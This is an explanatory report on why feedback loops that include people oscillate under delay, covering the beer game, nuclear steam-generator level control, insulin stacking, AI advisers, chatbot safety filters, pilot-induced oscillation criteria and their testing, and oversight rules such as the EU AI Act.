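At the upper limit, the error oscillates at a constant size. If the oscillation advances by an angle θ each period, the largest change between periods is 2·sin(θ/2) times the size of the oscillation, so g must equal 2·sin(θ/2). The change must also exactly oppose the error from d periods earlier, which requires θ = π/(2d+1).

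The gain limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period, 0.62 with two and 0.45 with three. For long delays, it approaches the value given by the crossover model's limit on gain times delay, with half a period added to the delay. At the limit, each full cycle lasts 4d + 2 periods, where d is the delay in periods. For the technician with two-day-old results, a cycle lasts ten days, which is slow enough that it is easy to mistake for the effect of something outside the tank.

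To see why counting earlier corrections works, let p(k) be the error that will remain once all of them have taken effect. If the technician removes a fraction g of p(k) instead of the latest measured error, then

p(k+1) = (1 − g)·p(k).

The delay no longer appears in the equation, and the error shrinks to zero for any g between 0 and 2. Safety filters that act on a predicted state handle delay the same way. The technician needs an accurate record of past corrections, and each correction must have the effect the technician expects.

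### Do people count corrections already under way?

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) compares ignoring pending corrections to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. Sterman used the Beer Distribution Game to test whether people do this. In the game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player orders from the next one up the chain and waits at least three or four weeks for delivery. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers bought four cases a week, then eight from week 5.

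Sterman analysed the 11 of 48 games that had reliable records. Stocks and orders oscillated, with an average period of 21 weeks. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so a four-case rise in customer demand became a 28-case rise in factory orders. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

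Sterman fitted each player's orders to a rule of the form

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·pending orders),

where α is the fraction of the gap that the player corrects each week and β is the weight given to orders that have not yet arrived. Both are best set at 1. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two-thirds.

This might be partly because only the retailers could see customer demand and the rules forbade players to talk to each other. But Sterman had found the same habit in an earlier experiment without these limits, described in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989). The 49 participants, who included engineering students, economists and company presidents, each played alone, with full information on the screen and no time limit. Each decided how much new production capacity to order for a simulated economy.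 Outside demand rose once, from 450 to 500 units. The average gap between capacity and demand was 31 times the best achievable, and only four people restored the balance within the 36 periods. For 27 of the 49, the fitted weight on pending orders was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This task was harder than one with only a delay because building capacity uses capacity, so each order added to the shortage it was meant to fix. When Sterman removed that link in a simulation and kept the participants' average settings, capacity settled quickly without oscillating. Partly ignoring pending orders can therefore be harmless in one process and destabilising in another.

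In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) made the beer game as easy as they could. Customer demand stayed at four cases a week, everyone knew this, and the game started in balance. It would have stayed in balance if every player had ordered four cases each week. None of the ten teams stayed close to that, and one factory player ordered 500 cases in a single week.

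The median player corrected 47% of the gap each week (α = 0.47) and gave pending orders a weight of 0.08 (β = 0.08). In the delay equation, a four-week wait for delivery corresponds to d = 3. The limit on α is then about 0.50, so a player with both median values would be just inside it. If the supplier runs out, which overordering can cause, and the wait grows to five weeks, the limit drops to about 0.39 and the same player's orders become unstable.

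In a second experiment, Croson and colleagues told all the players the best ordering rule, which counts pending orders. The median standard deviation of orders fell from 15.7 cases to 5.4, but the median weight players gave pending orders rose only from 0.08 to 0.10. It was only 0.14 when computers played the other three positions perfectly and the human player knew this.

Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than better counting. Some players wrote that they had ordered extra because they did not trust their teammates to order sensibly, which is a reasonable precaution rather than a failure to understand delay. Starting the game with 12 spare cases also reduced the oscillations. In a process plant, spare capacity in a tank can do the same, because it gives the operator less reason to react to every small change.

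### A level that first moves the wrong way

Nuclear plant operators face a harder version of this problem. In a pressurised-water reactor, a steam generator boils water to drive the turbine. The water is full of steam bubbles, so its level depends on their volume as well as the amount of water. Adding cooler feedwater condenses some of the bubbles, so the level falls before it rises, an effect called shrink. Drawing off more steam lowers the pressure, so the bubbles expand and the level rises while the amount of water is falling, an effect called swell.

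Suppose one extra unit of feedwater flow adds a centimetre of level per minute, but also lowers the reading by 3 centimetres for as long as the extra flow lasts. The level is 2 centimetres low, and the operator adds half a unit of flow for each centimetre of error:

1. The operator adds one unit, and the reading drops from 2 centimetres low to 5.
2. The operator raises the extra flow to 2.5 units, and the reading drops to 9.5 centimetres low.
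3. The operator keeps opening the valve, while the generator fills with more water than it needs.

This simple loop is stable only if K·c is less than 1, where K is the extra flow per centimetre of error and c is the drop in the reading per unit of flow. Here K·c is 1.5, so the loop is unstable. The limit would apply even if the operator reacted instantly, because the misleading reading comes from the process itself.

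To avoid being misled, an operator could compare the water flowing in with the steam flowing out, which shows whether the amount of water is rising or falling. But Shinskey explains in *Taming the Shrink-Swell Dragon* that at low power the flows are below the range of the flowmeters, so the controller has to rely on the level alone. Na (1998) likewise attributes the poor performance of conventional automatic controllers at low power to large errors in measured flow. So switching from manual to automatic control doesn't solve the problem by itself.

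The second reactor at Arkansas Nuclear One shut down automatically 15 times in 1984. According to *Trip reduction during reactor start-ups at Arkansas Nuclear One unit 2*, the most common cause was the steam-generator level during start-up, when operators controlled the feedwater by hand and struggled to keep the level between the shutdown limits. The company modified the plant in 1985 and reported that this eliminated the problem at low power. But the industry still has trouble with feedwater control, which Thomas, Whaley and Federico list among the leading contributors to unplanned outages in *Operational Challenges to Feedwater/Steam Generator Water Level Control*.

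### Insulin doses that add up

An automated insulin system measures glucose under the skin and adjusts a pump's insulin delivery every few minutes. The user usually still requests extra doses for meals and may also request them to correct high glucose. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, so doses can overlap, which clinicians call stacking.

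Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a user's glucose by 2 millimoles per litre. The reading is 12 and the target is 6, so the user takes three units. An hour later the reading is 11, because only half a unit has acted and the other 2.5 are still to come. A user who looks only at the new reading would take another 2.5 units, and glucose would eventually fall to 1, which is life-threatening.

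As a safeguard, the pump usually estimates this "insulin on board" and subtracts it from the suggested dose. In the example, the user needs 2.5 units and has 2.5 on board, so the pump suggests none. This is the technician's remedy of counting earlier corrections. In an automated system, the count has to include the user's doses and the extra insulin the algorithm has delivered by itself. If the user injects insulin with a pen and doesn't enter it, the algorithm may deliver more for the same high reading. Giving too much is especially dangerous because the pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already in the body.

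Insulin on board is an estimate, since absorption varies and the body's response to a dose changes with exercise and illness. The user also reacts to the system, and may eat after feeling unwell because of something the pump did, yet designers often treat meals and manual doses as random outside disturbances.

Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2025), in *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers*, model the user as both a controller and part of the process. Their model connects the user's mind, the user's body and the automatic controller. It represents the mind's spontaneous actions as random transitions and its responses to events as a set of approximate rules. A neural network then learns a function that certifies stability and safety together. Their theorem guarantees that the system meets its safety requirements with probability at least p if the user's actions stay within a region defined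 by the model. They demonstrated the method on insulin delivery and vehicle braking.

This captures a feedback path that a random-disturbance model leaves out, but the guarantee depends on the model of the user's mind being right. The strength of the guarantee also depends heavily on the period that p covers. If p were 0.99 for each day and the days were independent, the guarantee would still allow a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year.

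### When AI advises and the person acts

When the operator acts on advice, the loop still includes their reaction time, and reading the advice can add to the delay. *Embodying Human-Like Modes of Balance Control Through Human-In-the-Loop Dyadic Learning* (Mannan, Vimal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether advice can still help with a fast process. Nine people used a joystick to balance a simulated upside-down pendulum, which they saw only as a cloud of dots. Half of the dots jumped at random to imitate the disorientation that pilots can experience. Without correction, a small tilt would double about every 0.2 seconds.

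The adviser was a neural network trained on the movements of people who were good at balancing themselves in a physical rotating seat. When it predicted a crash, a red arrow showed which way to push. On average, people with the arrows crashed less, oscillated less and made fewer movements that worsened the tilt. Retraining the network on its disagreements with the participants improved results further, but by less.

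Mannan and colleagues call the results preliminary. Each person made three 30-second attempts without help, then worked with the AI in another session before trying the arrows, so practice could account for part of the gain. Practice is less likely to account for all of the gain, because earlier work found that people learn very little in such disorienting conditions.

In a slow process the operator has time to consider advice, and the question is whether the adviser counts pending corrections better than the operator. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, where 69 participants in a classroom ordered stock for three products, using real demand data. A standard formula suggested each order. In some games a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reviewed the formula's suggestion and explained its own. Higher scores mean more profit.

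| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| LLM, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, using the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, using the formula and the LLM's advice | 0.534 |
| LLM, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Advice therefore reduced error on average, and people did better when they made each decision than when they only gave occasional guidance. The average gain from combining the person and the LLM, compared with the better of the two alone, was clearly positive for one product and indistinguishable from zero for the other two.

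In one of the three games, some orders never arrived. The formula still counted them as on their way, so it suggested ordering too little, and the LLM did not always detect this. Participants often ordered more than the LLM advised. Counting pending corrections can therefore cause a new error if nobody checks that they take effect. A technician whose dosing pump has jammed would have the same problem, so a display should show which corrections are overdue as well as which are pending.

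Baek and colleagues measured profit rather than the size of the swings in orders, so their trial can't show whether the advice made the loop more stable. The trial also left out the alarms, procedures and coworkers that influence an operator in a plant or grid control room.

There is reason to expect some AI advice to make oscillation worse. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which LLMs playing the beer game, like Sterman's participants, did not fully account for pending orders. An operator who also undercounts pending orders would probably find such advice sensible. In Baek and colleagues' trial, the formula accounted for these orders, which may be one reason the combination worked.

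LLMs can also give different answers to the same question. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that the orders LLMs place can vary between runs even when demand and stocks are identical. In a loop with little stability margin, this variation could start an oscillation, as a pilot's small irregular movements can.

### A chatbot and its user as one loop

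A conversation with a chatbot is also a closed loop, because each answer can change what the user does, and the result can change what the user asks next. Bajcsy and Fisac propose analysing it with the same mathematics as a safety filter. In their example, a child who is home alone asks how to make popcorn. "Take a bowl" is harmless by itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl at the start, just as a safe car brakes well before a traffic jam.

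Bajcsy and Fisac divide the state of this loop into the outside world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal representation of the conversation, which is the only part the AI can access directly. Their filter works like the backup-based filters for cars and aircraft. It checks whether a cautious fallback policy could still prevent harm after the AI gives its proposed answer, whatever the user does within an allowed range. If not, the filter substitutes a safer answer.

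If the filter's predictions are accurate and the conversation starts in a state the filter approves, the system provably never enters the failure set, whichever AI proposes the answers. When this theorem was published in 2024, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems. Applying it to a chatbot requires three things that a braking car's designer already has.

The first is an agreed state. Distance and speed are enough to predict whether a car can stop, but there is no comparable list for a conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to take for a headache, swallows a painkiller, and asks again an hour later in a new conversation. The state has to include the first dose, which the new conversation may not mention. Without it, the chatbot, like the diner who keeps ordering dinner, could recommend more without accounting for what the user has already taken.

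A chatbot's designer also lacks a reliable model of how people respond. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate a range of replies. Simulated replies can reveal dangers, but the proof holds only if the range includes everything the real user might do, and a sample can miss a response that leads to harm. If the designer instead allows for every possible response, the filter would have to block much useful advice, because someone could misuse almost any of it.

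A measurable failure set is still missing. Bajcsy and Fisac count physical injury, financial ruin and psychological harm as failures, and they suggest defining them through designers' rules, the AI's common sense, users' feedback and inferences from users' behaviour. But a chatbot often can't observe whether harm has happened, so the theorem relies on the AI's own assessment. The theorem guarantees only that the AI never reaches a state in which it judges that the user may have been harmed. An AI that is bad at recognising harm could meet this condition while its users get hurt.

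Engineers can look for hazards in such loops without equations. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a safety engineering method that examines each part of a control loop for ways it could lead to an accident. They have so far worked through only a simple kind of loop, and list controllers that combine people and AI among the cases they have not fully addressed.

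Advice on a narrow task would be easier to start with than open conversation. For insulin dosing, the state can include the glucose reading and the insulin on board, a glucose level below a set threshold can count as failure, and the pump's records show how a user responds to suggested doses. A designer could then test the filter's predictions about the user before relying on them.

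## How is a human-machine loop tested and approved before use?

Before putting a shared loop into service, a designer has to show that it works with people in it. Aircraft engineers start with a mathematical model of the operator, which lets them try thousands of settings with little effort. Next they put people in a simulator, where a growing oscillation can't injure anyone. Then they test the real aircraft, beginning well inside its limits.

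Every step can miss faults. A calculation covers only what the operator model includes. Pilots in simulators could not reproduce the YF-22's oscillation, and trials of the real F-14 went well until its pilots aimed at the refuelling basket itself.

Tests need tasks that require tight control from the operator. In *Application of pilot induced oscillations prediction criteria to rotorcraft* (Mariano, Guglieri and Ragazzi, 2011), a pilot flew a simulated helicopter with its actuators slowed to a bandwidth of 1.5 cycles per second. The pilot had no trouble accelerating to 40 knots in eight seconds, but reported a tendency to oscillate when the task was to pitch the nose down 15 degrees in two seconds.

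Flight testers also vary how hard the pilot tries to correct errors. In *Suppression of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)* (Johnson, 2002), pilots started with gentle movements, then chased a moving target while trying to eliminate all error, and finally tracked it in whatever way worked best. Chasing every error is artificial, but it prevents pilots from hiding a poor design by controlling the aircraft more gently.

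### Predicting oscillation from the aircraft's lag

Hoh and Hodgkinson proposed the bandwidth and phase delay criterion in 1982. It needs no model of the pilot, and an engineer applies it to pitch in four steps:

1. Measure or calculate how the pitch angle responds to stick swings at many frequencies.
2. Find ω180, the frequency at which the pitch angle lags the stick by 180 degrees. A pilot who moves the stick in simple proportion to the error cannot control tightly at that frequency.
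3. Find the bandwidth, which is the lower of two frequencies. At one, the lag is 135 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 45. At the other, the response is twice as large as at ω180, which leaves a gain margin of two.
4. Calculate the phase delay,

τp = (φ − π) / (2·ω180),

where φ is the lag, in radians, at twice ω180.

Phase delay measures how steeply the lag rises with frequency beyond ω180. If it is large, a pilot who steers only slightly faster loses a lot of stability margin.

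Suppose the lag is 180 degrees at 4 radians per second and 260 degrees at 8. The extra 80 degrees is 1.40 radians, so the phase delay is 1.40/8, or about 0.17 seconds. Mariano and colleagues used thresholds that class an aircraft as prone to PIO if its phase delay is about 0.19 seconds or more, and as not susceptible if the delay is below 0.14 seconds and the bandwidth is at least 1 radian per second. This aircraft's delay falls between the two thresholds, so its classification also depends on how quickly the flight path responds.

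For the helicopter that Mariano and colleagues studied, the criterion predicted PIO once the actuators' bandwidth fell to about 1.4 cycles per second. This was too optimistic, because the pilot already noticed a slight tendency at 2.5. They suspected that the simulator's own delay, which nobody had measured, explained the difference. They made the prediction match by adding a delay of 0.07 seconds to the calculation, a figure chosen for that purpose. With 0.15 seconds, the most that US guidance allowed for one class of helicopter simulator, the predicted threshold in hover would have been 14 cycles per second. Unless testers measure the delay, they can't tell whether a problem comes from the helicopter or the simulator.

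### Predicting oscillation from a rate limit

Bandwidth and phase delay describe an aircraft that responds in proportion to the stick, so an engineer needs another method for the sudden lag of an actuator at its top speed. The German aerospace centre DLR developed one in the late 1990s, the open-loop onset point criterion:

1. Represent the pilot as a constant gain. Set it so that the loop's lag at crossover is between 120 degrees, for a relaxed pilot, and 160 degrees, for an aggressive one.
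2. Choose a stick amplitude A. Find the lowest frequency ω at which the command to the actuator just reaches its top speed V:

   ω · A · G(ω) = V,

   where G(ω) is the size of the actuator command per degree of stick.
3. Take the rate limit out of the model, cut the loop at that point, and calculate the loop's gain and lag at ω.
4. Plot the gain and lag on a chart with DLR's stability boundary. A point above the boundary predicts oscillation.

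The gain matters because extra lag does little harm at a frequency where the loop's gain is well below one. If the gain is still above one when the limit takes effect, the limit adds lag at a frequency where the pilot is controlling tightly.

In Mariano and colleagues' helicopter, a full stick swing of 11 degrees drives an actuator with a top speed of 75 degrees per second to that limit at a frequency of 6.2 radians per second. The loop's gain at that frequency is 0.47, and the criterion predicts no pilot-induced oscillation (PIO). If the top speed is only 20 degrees per second, the actuator reaches it at 2.8 radians per second, where the gain is 1.86, and the criterion predicts PIO.

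The verdict depends heavily on the stick amplitude, which the engineer has to choose. These are the results for the same helicopter in hover:

| Stick amplitude | Highest actuator speed at which the criterion predicts PIO |
|---|---|
| 3° | 17° per second |
| 4.5° | 24° per second |
| 6° | 31° per second |
| 7.5° | 38° per second |

In the simulator, the pilot noticed a slight tendency to oscillate at 25 degrees per second when capturing a pitch angle. With an amplitude of 4.5 degrees, the criterion gives nearly the same value, and the pilot's average stick input was 4.7 degrees. Mariano and colleagues sensibly recommend using a typical amplitude instead of the maximum, as the theory behind the criterion requires, but they learned the typical amplitude by having someone fly the task. They also tested only one pilot, for one hour.

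As applied here, both criteria concern the aircraft's pitch angle. The National Research Council's 1997 assessment of criteria also covered only pitch and roll attitude, where most of the research had been done. A good result therefore leaves other tasks untested, such as holding a height or a distance.

### Detecting an oscillation in flight

A detector looks for an oscillation that has already begun. The Real-time Oscillation Verifier, or ROVER, finds the peaks in the pilot's commands and in the aircraft's response and compares them. Johnson's version reported a severe PIO when four conditions held together:

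- the pitch rate oscillated at between 1 and 8 radians per second
- the pitch rate exceeded 12 degrees per second
- the commanded elevator movement exceeded 5 degrees
- the command and the pitch rate were more than 65 degrees out of step

Four pilots tested the detector in October 2001 on the VISTA F-16, which was set up to imitate aircraft with various delays and rate limits. Johnson compared the detector's output with the pilots' PIO ratings. It detected 96 of the 105 oscillations, but it also raised an alarm in 35 of the 53 runs without one. It was right in 72% of the runs, while an alarm that went off on every run would have been right in 66%.

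Many false alarms came from vigorous flying. In runs without a PIO, the detector gave false alarms in 6 of 15 for one pilot and in 11 of 13 for another who moved the stick more aggressively.

Johnson later adjusted the thresholds, using the runs in which pilots could fly as they liked. The detector then detected 76% of the oscillations, gave no false alarm in 88% of the other runs, and was correct 82% of the time overall. It would probably score lower on new flights, because Johnson chose the thresholds to fit these runs.

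Oscillations are also much rarer in service than in a test designed to cause them. If one run in a hundred contained a PIO, the adjusted detector would catch 76 of the 100 PIOs in 10,000 runs and raise 1,188 false alarms, so about 6% of its alarms would be real. Ordinary flying is gentler than target tracking and should cause fewer false alarms, but the number is hard to estimate from a test made up mostly of oscillations.

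When the detector triggered, a filter weakened the pilot's commands in the same frequency range. In the runs where pilots tried to correct every error, this improved the PIO rating in 39 of 67 comparisons and worsened it in 8. Most of the harm came when the filter switched off, because the aircraft received the pilot's full command at once, and a larger oscillation often followed. The same thing happens to the tank's valve when someone reconnects a controller without matching it first. Johnson suggests restoring the pilot's command gradually. Tests of any such device need to cover the moment it switches off.

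### How accurate are models of the operator?

The choice of operator model can change whether an aircraft appears prone to oscillation in simulation. *A survey of human pilot models for study of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)* (2021) compared the crossover model, Tustin's model from the 1940s and the precision model, which represents the pilot's nerves and muscles in more detail. Each simulated pilot flew three versions of an aircraft model: the original, one with a low tendency to PIO and one with a high tendency. None of the pilot models produced a PIO at normal gain. At high gain, only the crossover model produced one on all three versions, though oscillations typically lasted longest with Tustin's model.

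No human pilots flew in the comparison, so it can't show which model is most accurate. Predicting more oscillations doesn't make a model better either, because a model that finds a PIO in every aircraft doesn't help a designer choose between them.

Bachelder and Aponso, who found in 2022 that no reliable quantitative predictor existed, proposed a measure of their own. Let ωc be the crossover frequency and ω180 now be the frequency at which the lag of the whole loop, pilot included, reaches 180 degrees. Their measure is

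(ω180 − ωc) / ω180,

and they treat values below about 27% as a warning. In the crossover model this equals the phase margin divided by 90 degrees, so the cutoff corresponds to a margin of about 24 degrees. In the earlier worked example, the loop with 25% more gain would just pass, at 28%, and the loop with 0.15 seconds more delay would fail, at 14%.

The cutoff comes from 108 runs by one person, who flew 36 combinations of stick stiffness, stick sensitivity and aircraft response. Only one combination produced the oscillation repeatedly. The cutoff separated that combination's three runs from all but one of the other 105, but Bachelder and Aponso chose the cutoff after seeing the runs.

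They then applied a simulated pilot to two aircraft configurations that test pilots had flown years before. For the configuration with poor ratings, the measure fell from 67% to 30% as the simulated pilot's crossover frequency rose from 1 to 2.2 radians per second, and the loop became unstable at 2.45. For the configuration with good ratings, the measure was still 32% at 5 radians per second.

Bachelder, Aponso and Bjorkman (2024), in *PIO and Handling Qualities Prediction Using the USAFTPS Bjorkman PIO Data Set*, predicted pilots' ratings from how quickly an oscillation dies away. They predicted a minimum and a maximum for each case because pilots disagree. The predictions closely matched ratings from one flight study and one NASA simulator study. This weakens the claim that no prediction method works, although matching existing ratings is easier than predicting them for an aircraft nobody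 has flown.

Another approach is to fit a model to a particular pilot. Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, recorded a pilot moving a simulated quadcopter to a marker 10 or 20 metres away, three times at each distance. They searched for the six parameter values that made a linear pilot model best reproduce the quadcopter's path in all six runs. In one example, a model fitted to the pilot's joystick commands never reached the marker, while one fitted to the vehicle's response did.

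All six runs were used to fit the model, leaving none to test it, so its accuracy on a new run is unknown. Matching the path also does not ensure that the model reproduces the pilot's stick movements, because two pilots can fly much the same path with different ones. The size and speed of those movements determine whether an actuator reaches its rate limit.

### What a run of successes proves

With predictions this uncertain, approval depends heavily on trials, and trials with people are usually few. In the F-16 flights, Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 test points as successes. Suppose these had been 14 independent repeats of one test with a failure probability of p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^14. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

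p = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19.

A system that fails almost one time in five could therefore pass all 14. If one of the 14 had failed, the bound would be about 30%.

| Independent trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Repeated runs by the same person are not independent, because that person's reaction time, arm and habits affect every run. If a fault always appears with some pilots and never with others, 14 runs by one pilot count as a single trial, and the upper bound is 95%. With two pilots, the bound is 78%.

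The truth usually lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number by each person, and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same person. With two pilots, seven runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 14 runs are worth 3.5, and the bound rises to about 58%. Two pilots are also far too few to estimate ρ. A tester who can afford only 14 runs learns more about the range of operators from 14 people than from two, provided that each has had enough practice.

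Runs can also share other conditions, such as the aircraft, the software version or a week of calm weather. If engineers change the software after the tenth run, the first ten count only partly as evidence about the new version.

Counting only passes and failures leaves out how close a design is to trouble. Mariano and colleagues slowed the actuators in stages until the pilot began to oscillate, which showed how far the original design was from that point. A tester can do the same by adding delay or making the stick more sensitive. Passing with an extra 0.2 seconds of delay is stronger evidence than passing at the normal setting.

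### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns whether a person can intervene. People must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of the risk of relying on it too much, overriding its output, and stopping it safely. The article sets no test of whether the process settles after they intervene. On three 737 MAX flights, the crews could override MCAS and switch off the stabiliser's motor, yet two of the flights crashed. The Act separately requires risk management and testing, which could lead a manufacturer to run trials with operators.

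The article covers AI in many medical devices and in safety components of water, gas and electricity supplies. It does not apply directly to most AI in aircraft and cars, which the Act leaves to aviation and vehicle safety laws. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the article's duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as utility supplies, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a manufacturer has to check the version in force.

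ASTM International's F3269, a standard for run-time monitors in aircraft, describes how to surround a complex function with a monitor and a trusted backup that takes over before the aircraft leaves its limits. The evidence centres on whether the monitor and backup work, but both can work perfectly while the pilot and aircraft oscillate inside the limits, as the F-16 did near its altitude floor.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with one as a team. It includes objectives for how the person and the system share tasks and information. The guidance is not binding, and it sets no stability margin for the control loop that includes the person.

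The ordinary rules on aircraft handling contain the strongest requirement for evidence about the combined loop. US regulations require a transport aircraft to be safely controllable and manoeuvrable in every phase of normal flight, in the transitions between phases, and in icing. An applicant can't show this without considering the pilot. The *Topic 15 Pilot Induced Oscillations Recommendation Report* (2020) applies the requirement to pilot-induced oscillations and recommends guidance for the FAA to issue, including on oscillations that pass through the pilot's body. It was written by the Flight Test Harmonization Working Group, part of a committee that advises the FAA on its rules.

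The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) describes flight tests that a manufacturer can use to show compliance with the handling rules. The methods are optional, as the FAA explained in the guide's first edition. A manufacturer may propose others but must still show that pilots can control the aircraft safely.
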